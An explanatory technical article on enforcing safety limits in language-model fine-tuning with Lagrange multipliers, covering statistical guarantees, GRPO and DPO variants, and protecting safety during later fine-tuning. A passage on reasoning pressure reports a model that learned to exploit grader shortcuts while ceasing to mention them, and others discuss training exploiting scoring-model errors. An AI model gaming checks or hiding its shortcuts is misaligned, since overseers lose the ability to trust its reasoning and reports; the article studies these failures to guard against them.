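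In 30 runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1,000 training prompts and δ = 0.1, the method never returned a model that violated the limit on a large held-out set. Thirty successes are just enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 10 per cent. But every candidate passed the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one.

In a second experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained once at each of five cost limits from 0 down to −12. Safe RLHF missed the two strictest limits, while the new method met all five. GPT-4 judged the new method's response more harmless on 46 of 100 test prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29.

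The guarantee covers only the cost model's scores, and the limit of 0 on those scores has no clear meaning here. Safe RLHF sets the zero point using labels that mark responses as safe or unsafe, but Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model without such labels. An average cost below 0 therefore doesn't imply that the typical response is harmless.

The t-test also assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which is a poor assumption if the harm comes from rare, severe failures. If 1 response in 1,000 is severely harmful, a sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, and the measured standard deviation then doesn't reflect the severe failures. A developer can test the rate of severe failures directly with an exact binomial bound. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 test prompts with no failures.

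### How training exploits errors in the cost model

Fresh prompts don't help if the cost model makes the same mistakes on them. Training also makes those mistakes more common, because it favours any response with a low score, whether or not the score is right.

The formula for the best response under a KL penalty gives the size of this effect. Suppose two responses are equally helpful and equally harmful, but the cost model scores one 0.3 too low. With λ = 2 and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the underestimated response relative to the other by e⁶, or about 400. If such responses make up 0.1 per cent of the reference model's harmful responses, training raises their share to 29 per cent.

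The exponent is proportional to λ, and a stricter limit usually needs a larger λ. A stricter limit therefore tends to shift more probability toward harmful responses that the cost model misses, even as the measured violation falls.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* measured a similar effect in a reward model for general preferences, using a more capable model as the source of correct judgments. As training went on, the language model produced more responses containing words that the reward model's training data didn't support in that context. The reward model picked the better response in 75.9 per cent of comparisons for supported responses but only 58.1 per cent for unsupported ones, where guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The paper's remedy is to give unsupported words the lowest possible value during training.

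A hand-made measure of safety can fail as well. Entesari and Fazlyab repeated their film-review experiment with a safer version of the smallest model, which gave harmful responses to 20.4 per cent of the test prompts. Constrained fine-tuning raised this to 37.8 per cent. They attribute the rise partly to their measure, since the log-probabilities of fixed safe responses evidently did not capture some of the added safety. They also had not retuned the constraint settings for the safer model.

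### Training pressure on the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. Developers read it to detect shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in an automatic grader instead of solving the task. If training also acts on the reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still using them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

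In a comparable run without this pressure, the model's output mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is evidence that the pressure caused the change. The affected run was small and not part of any production model.

The run didn't test an outer loop, but one that limited mentions of shortcuts would have had the same problem. Mentions fell as shortcuts in the solutions increased, so the loop would have been less and less likely to raise the multiplier. A loop that measured shortcuts in the solutions would have raised it.

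This suggests using one scoring model for the learner and a different one for the outer loop, as Cotter and colleagues do with data. The learner would never optimise the second model's score directly, and the multipliers offer little scope for exploiting its errors. If the learner's scoring model missed some kind of harm that the other detected, the violation would persist and the multiplier would keep rising. This would alert the developer to the problem, though it wouldn't make the assistant safe. The two scoring models would need to miss different kinds of harm, which is unlikely if the developer trains both on the same labels.

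### Different prompts after deployment

Chittepu and colleagues note that their guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and deployment. Users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and prompts that were rare in training may become common.

Suppose an assistant has an average harm score of 0.08 on ordinary prompts and 0.9 on attacks. If 2 per cent of the training prompts are attacks, the overall average is 0.096, which meets the limit of 0.1. If attacks make up 10 per cent of prompts after deployment, the average becomes 0.162, although the assistant hasn't changed.

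A developer can require the limit to hold for a range of prompt distributions. In this example, if attacks may make up to 10 per cent of prompts and ordinary prompts still average 0.08, the average on attacks must be at most 0.28. *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (2020) applies this approach to classifiers, requiring fairness under every reweighting of the training examples within a given set. The learner still solves an ordinary weighted classification problem. The other player now looks for the worst weights as well as the multipliers, by trying a grid of possible group sizes, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of groups.

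Reweighting can make a rare kind of prompt count for more, but it can't add a kind that is missing from the data. Safety on the missing kinds depends on how well the trained behaviour generalises. An outer loop can't check this, because it measures the constraint only on the prompts in the data.

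## Using the outer loop in a safety fine-tuning pipeline

A developer needs five modules to add a safety limit to an existing fine-tuning pipeline. The table shows what passes between them and what replacing one affects.

| Module | Takes in | Passes on | What else must change if the developer replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring models | Prompts and responses | One score per response for each quality | The constraint levels, because the scale changes |
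| Constraint levels | A decision about acceptable harm | One number per constraint | Nothing, but the multipliers need time to adjust |
| Multiplier update | Average scores and levels | One multiplier per constraint | Nothing |
| Learner | Scores and multipliers | A trained model | The form in which it receives the multipliers |
| Evaluation | The trained model and unseen prompts | Measured values with error margins | Nothing |

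*SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot arms, is a clear example of a pipeline with these modules. A video model predicts what the camera would see during a planned movement, so the robot doesn't have to hit anything while it learns. One network scores the predicted frames for task success, and another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. The outer loop compares the mean cost with a limit of 0.2 and changes the multiplier by 0.05 times the difference.

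The developer could replace the success network without changing anything on the safety side. But the limit of 0.2 makes sense only for this cost, which is the average over the 16 riskiest steps. If the cost were the average over all steps, the same limit would allow far more contact.

Learners take different inputs. PPO takes a reward for each response, while DPO takes pairs of responses with one marked as preferred. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* enforces lower bounds on secondary objectives directly from such pairs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* passes the combined score to an existing sampler rather than to a learner.

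### What the developer gains

Most of the training code stays the same. Ramirez and colleagues point to two libraries that support Lagrangian training, Cooper and TFCO. They also argue that constraint levels are easier to reuse on new models than penalty coefficients, because a level has the same units as the measured quantity. An auditor can check a stated limit by measuring the finished model, without knowing how the developer trained it.

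The final multipliers show which requirements most restrict the objective. Near the optimum, slightly relaxing a requirement improves the objective by about λ times the change in its limit. In the two-response example with λ = 1.85, lowering the required safety gain from 0.20 to 0.19 raises the objective by 0.018, close to the predicted 0.0185.

Multipliers for different requirements aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the units. Measuring a rate in percentage points instead of fractions, for example, makes its multiplier 100 times smaller. Comparing the effects of realistic changes is better. If λ is 2 for the harm score and 0.01 for response length in words, relaxing the harm limit by 0.01 improves the objective by 0.02, whereas allowing ten more words improves it by 0.1.

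### Learners that rescale the objective

Interpreting a multiplier as the reward deducted per unit of constraint violation assumes that the learner optimises the Lagrangian it receives. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, does not quite do this. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the response. GRPO needs no value function, the second network that PPO uses to predict rewards.

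The obvious way to add a constraint is to combine reward and cost first and then normalise the sum. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that this distorts the weights. Write S for the combined score λ_R·r − λ·c, where the weights λ_R and λ sum to 1 when there is one constraint. If Z_r and Z_c are the reward and cost after separate normalisation, the advantage is

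(λ_R·σ_r/σ_S)·Z_r − (λ·σ_c/σ_S)·Z_c

where σ_r, σ_c and σ_S are the group's standard deviations. The effective weight on the cost therefore depends on how much the rewards and costs happen to vary within the group.

Suppose the cost has a weight of 0.01. In one group, all responses earn the same reward, but half incur a cost of 1. The combined scores differ by 0.01 and have a standard deviation of 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training discourages the costly responses as strongly as it would with a weight of 1.

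Girgis and colleagues instead normalise reward and cost separately and apply the multipliers afterwards:

λ_R·Z_r − λ·Z_c

The advantages in the example are then +0.01 and −0.01, so the small weight has a small effect.

Normalising rewards and costs separately makes the multipliers more effective as controls, but it doesn't restore the original Lagrangian, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. It changes the ratio between reward and cost within each group. If rewards have a standard deviation of 2 and costs one of 0.1, a unit of cost counts 20 times as much, relative to a unit of reward, as it would under the multipliers alone. Normalising the combined score preserves this ratio and distorts only how much different groups count. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the Lagrangian, but the size of the updates would then depend on the scale of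 the scores.

The first experiment used a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged. The limit on each kind of violation was 1 per cent. With the combined score, violations fell almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. With separate normalisation, the agent used the violations it was allowed, and results varied less across five runs. In a related test with fixed weights, a lava weight of only 0.01 made the combined version avoid lava almost completely. The worked example suggests a reason, since the agent earned a reward only at the goal and so the trajectories in many groups probably differed only in their costs.

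The second experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan driving routes. At least 99 per cent of routes had to avoid collisions that were the car's fault, and equally strict limits applied to staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. The table shows the benchmark's overall score, from 0 to 1, and how often the car stayed on the drivable area in real scenes.

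| Method | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | On drivable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| GRPO, fixed weights, separate normalisation | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| GRPO, adjusted multipliers, combined score | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| GRPO, adjusted multipliers, separate normalisation | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
| PPO, adjusted multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

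The fixed weights in the second row were chosen with the starting model's weaknesses in mind. Adjusting the multipliers helped more than the choice of normalisation did, at least in real scenes. But none of the methods reached 99 per cent on the drivable area in these difficult test scenes. PPO avoided collisions in 98.6 per cent of real scenes, against 95.7 per cent for GRPO with separate normalisation, but made slower progress along the route.

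With the combined score, the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum, but the model still missed the target, while progress along the route kept improving. This may be the same distortion in reverse, because when every route in a group meets the constraints, normalisation restores the reward to full strength, however small its weight.

The last experiment used school maths problems. The objective was to keep answers short, with correctness and formatting as constraints. Separate normalisation raised the share of correct answers from 64 to 71 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 75 to 80 per cent at 3 billion, and from 73 to 89 per cent at 7 billion, where it also doubled the length of the answers. PPO with adjusted multipliers reached only 60 and 64 per cent at the two smaller sizes, but matched the 89 per cent at the largest.

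### When DPO and RLHF have different solutions

A developer may replace PPO with DPO because both start from the same objective. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two are equivalent only under a condition on the reference model. For a pair of responses, let δ be the log-probability of the preferred one minus that of the rejected one. If the preferred response has a reward advantage of Δr, the RLHF solution is

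δ = δ_ref + Δr/β

With β = 0.1 and Δr = 0.5, training should raise δ by 5. If the reference model starts at δ = −8, the KL penalty makes −3 the best compromise, even though it still favours the rejected response by about 20 to 1. The DPO loss, however, keeps falling as δ rises, so nothing in the loss stops δ at −3.

Yang and colleagues find that the RLHF solution favours the rejected response in 45.5 per cent of the preference pairs they tested with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. Δr/β averaged only 0.20, while δ_ref had a standard deviation of about 47. Some of this spread may come from differences in response length, since longer responses usually have lower total probability.

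Their condition identifies pairs where the two methods train toward opposite preferences. But if each pair has one fixed label, the DPO loss has no finite minimum, so the targets differ even when the condition holds. The targets match when the loss includes both possible labels, weighted by σ(Δr) and 1 − σ(Δr), because the average loss is then lowest exactly at the RLHF solution, whatever its sign. A developer with scoring models can calculate these weights directly, whereas MoCAN, the one-run method, approximates them with random labels.

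Fixed labels also weaken the outer loop's control. If the label records only which response has the higher combined score, changing the multiplier λ matters only when it changes which response that is. Raising λ from 3 to 4 has no effect on a pair in which the safer response already scores higher at λ = 3.

Yang and colleagues propose adding a margin to the DPO loss, so that training pushes harder towards the preferred response. They tested this on a model they had first made worse by training it on rejected responses from 20 per cent of the data. Its length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark was 27.6 per cent with the margin and 17.2 per cent with ordinary DPO. But the margin changes the objective again, so the trained model is still not the best response that the outer loop assumes.

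### Starting each call from the previous model

To save computation, a pipeline often starts each learner call from the model produced by the previous call instead of the original one. The earlier guarantees allow this, since they require only that each call come close to the best response. But the starting point can affect how close a call comes. If training with a high multiplier has made the model refuse everything, its samples contain no helpful answers to reinforce, and lowering the multiplier may not restore them.

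A separate problem arises if the previous model also becomes the new reference model, as in the three rounds of Safe RLHF. With exact training and unchanged scoring models, the result after K rounds is

π_K ∝ π_ref · exp([(r − λ₁c) + … + (r − λ_K c)]/β)

The final model is the best response to the average of all K multipliers, with a KL weight of β/K. For example, if the multipliers in three rounds are 4, 1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the final model corresponds to a multiplier of 2 and a KL weight of 0.033. Taking the last multiplier as the weight on safety would give 1, half the true value.

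A developer can test for both problems by training once more from the original model with the final multipliers. If the new model has a clearly better Lagrangian value, training through the sequence of earlier models has kept the learner from finding as good a solution.

### Fine-tuning after the constraint

The outer loop controls a model only while it trains. When a customer later fine-tunes the model for another task, the new objective usually contains no safety constraint. Entesari and Fazlyab address this by limiting how many safe responses become less likely. Two other methods from 2026 protect parts of the model that seem important for refusals.

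*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares a safety-trained model with its untrained base version to find the tokens, or pieces of text, whose probability rises most with safety training. These include "I", "cannot" and "but". Making 50 such tokens more likely in the base model reduced the success rate of attacks from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent, while doing the same for random tokens had almost no effect. During later fine-tuning, the paper's method, PACT, penalises changes in the relative probabilities of these tokens.

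They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. Before fine-tuning, 7 per cent of attacks from the HarmBench test set succeeded.

| Task | Attacks that succeed, plain fine-tuning | Attacks that succeed, PACT | Accuracy, plain fine-tuning | Accuracy, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 94.5% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
| Film reviews | 95.0% | 20.5% | 95.9% | 92.8% |
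| News topics | 95.0% | 13.5% | 89.9% | 89.1% |

The choice of tokens explains only part of the improvement. On news topics, penalising changes to all tokens left the attack rate at 73 per cent, and restricting the penalty to the selected tokens reduced it to 69 per cent. Giving more weight to the most important tokens brought it to 51.5 per cent. The largest drop, to 10.5 per cent, came from changing the reference predictions. Even the safety-trained model becomes less likely to refuse when given a harmful training example, so PACT mixes into the reference the predictions that model makes without the user's prompt.

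*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restricts both the weights and the internal activations. Before fine-tuning, the method records the inputs to certain layers while the model refuses harmful prompts. It projects every weight update onto directions that barely change those layers' outputs on those inputs. Projection is practical here because the permitted updates form a simple linear space, unlike the set of models that meet a limit on average harm. The method also adds a penalty that keeps internal features associated with refusal close to their original values.

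With Peng and colleagues' method, Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses 10.8 per cent of the time, averaged over three tasks, compared with 52.5 per cent after plain fine-tuning. For Llama-3-8B, the share fell from 66.0 to 9.8 per cent. Both models were also slightly more accurate than with plain fine-tuning. But when half of the film-review data was harmful, Llama-2-7B still gave harmful responses 31 per cent of the time. Peng and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their method needs access to the weights.

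The studies found different amounts of damage from ordinary data. Peng and colleagues saw high rates of harmful responses after fine-tuning on benign tasks, whereas Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean news data raised the attack rate only from 7 to 8 per cent. The two studies used different models, training settings and harm tests.

Neither method lets the developer set a maximum harm rate. PACT, for example, uses a fixed penalty with a weight of 3. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can apply such protections, but someone who downloads a model's weights can leave the protections out.

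### Cost of meeting one constraint

The table compares four ways to meet the same limit, using figures from the studies above. The figures exclude training the scoring models and running the final evaluation.

| Approach | Training runs | Responses sampled to set the multiplier | Models in memory during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty search with PPO | About 7 | None beyond PPO's own samples | Policy, reference, two scoring models, one or two value functions |
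| Alternating updates with PPO | 1 | None beyond PPO's own samples | Same as above |
| Precomputed multiplier, then DPO | 1 | 60,000 to 128,000, once | Policy and reference |
| Several DPO runs | 1 per multiplier value, for example 4 | A new set after each run | Policy and reference |

The figure of seven runs comes from the digit classifier of Ramirez and colleagues, so a language model might need more or fewer. Alternating updates need the fewest runs and no separate sampling, but the developer may have to repeat the run if the multiplier oscillates. GRPO would save memory for the methods in the first two rows by removing the value functions.

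Precomputing the multiplier is especially efficient when the developer wants to compare several limits, because they can all share one round of sampling. Comparing three limits then takes one round of sampling and three training runs. Several DPO runs are worth the extra compute if the first model misses its limit. The methods in the DPO rows need the scoring models only between training runs, when memory is less of a constraint.

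Applying the multiplier while generating text requires no training. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, choosing the best of several sampled responses came close to the results of fine-tuning. A developer can therefore use this method to test whether the model stays helpful enough under a given limit before starting a training run.

### What to log

At every multiplier update, the operator should record the multipliers, the average reward, each average cost with its standard error, and the KL divergence from the original model. The log should also identify the prompts and the versions of the scoring models. Standard errors matter because batches are small. If costs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 64 responses has a standard error of about 0.04, so a single average of 0.12 doesn't show that the model exceeds a limit of 0.1.

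| Symptom | Possible causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The multiplier keeps growing | The limit is infeasible, or the learner cannot find a model that meets it | Measure a model that should comply, such as one that refuses everything |
| Cost and multiplier rise and fall in cycles | The multiplier changes too fast or responds to old costs | Reduce its step size or add damping |
| The cost stays well below the limit, but the multiplier stays positive | The multiplier falls too slowly, or the learner amplifies it | Compare the multiplier with its effective weight in the updates |
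| The multiplier rises, but the cost doesn't fall | The learner rescales the objective or has stopped exploring | Train briefly at two fixed multipliers and compare the costs |
| Training cost meets the limit, but held-out cost does not | Overfitting, or different kinds of prompts | Measure the constraint on separate data during training |
| Held-out cost meets the limit, but people find more harm | The model exploits errors in the scoring model | Label a random sample by hand |

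The optimistic updates of Li and colleagues are one way to damp cycles. A multiplier can also stay positive on a slack constraint because of how the software limits the multiplier's range. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports this for the tanh function, which confines its output to values between −1 and 1. If the multiplier is tanh(z), its slope is only 0.02 when the multiplier is 0.99. A change in z then moves the multiplier about one-fiftieth as much as it would near z = 0, so the multiplier is slow to fall.

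The last row of the table requires a measure of how well the scoring model agrees with the truth. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tracks the Matthews correlation coefficient between a judge's verdicts and the correct answers, and treats a decline during training as reward hacking. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. It suits safety labels better than accuracy does. If 97 per cent of responses are harmless, a judge that approves everything is 97 per cent accurate but detects none of the harmful ones.

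### Use by large developers

Researchers at large companies have published work on constrained fine-tuning. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), from Meta's GenAI and FAIR groups, presents constrained generative policy optimisation, which uses several judges and addresses reward hacking and conflicts between goals, two problems of training on many tasks at once. Moskovitz and colleagues included a researcher at Google DeepMind, but they ran their constrained RLHF experiments only on GPT-2.

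These papers show research interest, but neither is evidence that Meta or Google has trained a released model with an outer loop. To audit such a model, an outsider would need the constraint levels, the final multipliers and the held-out measurements.
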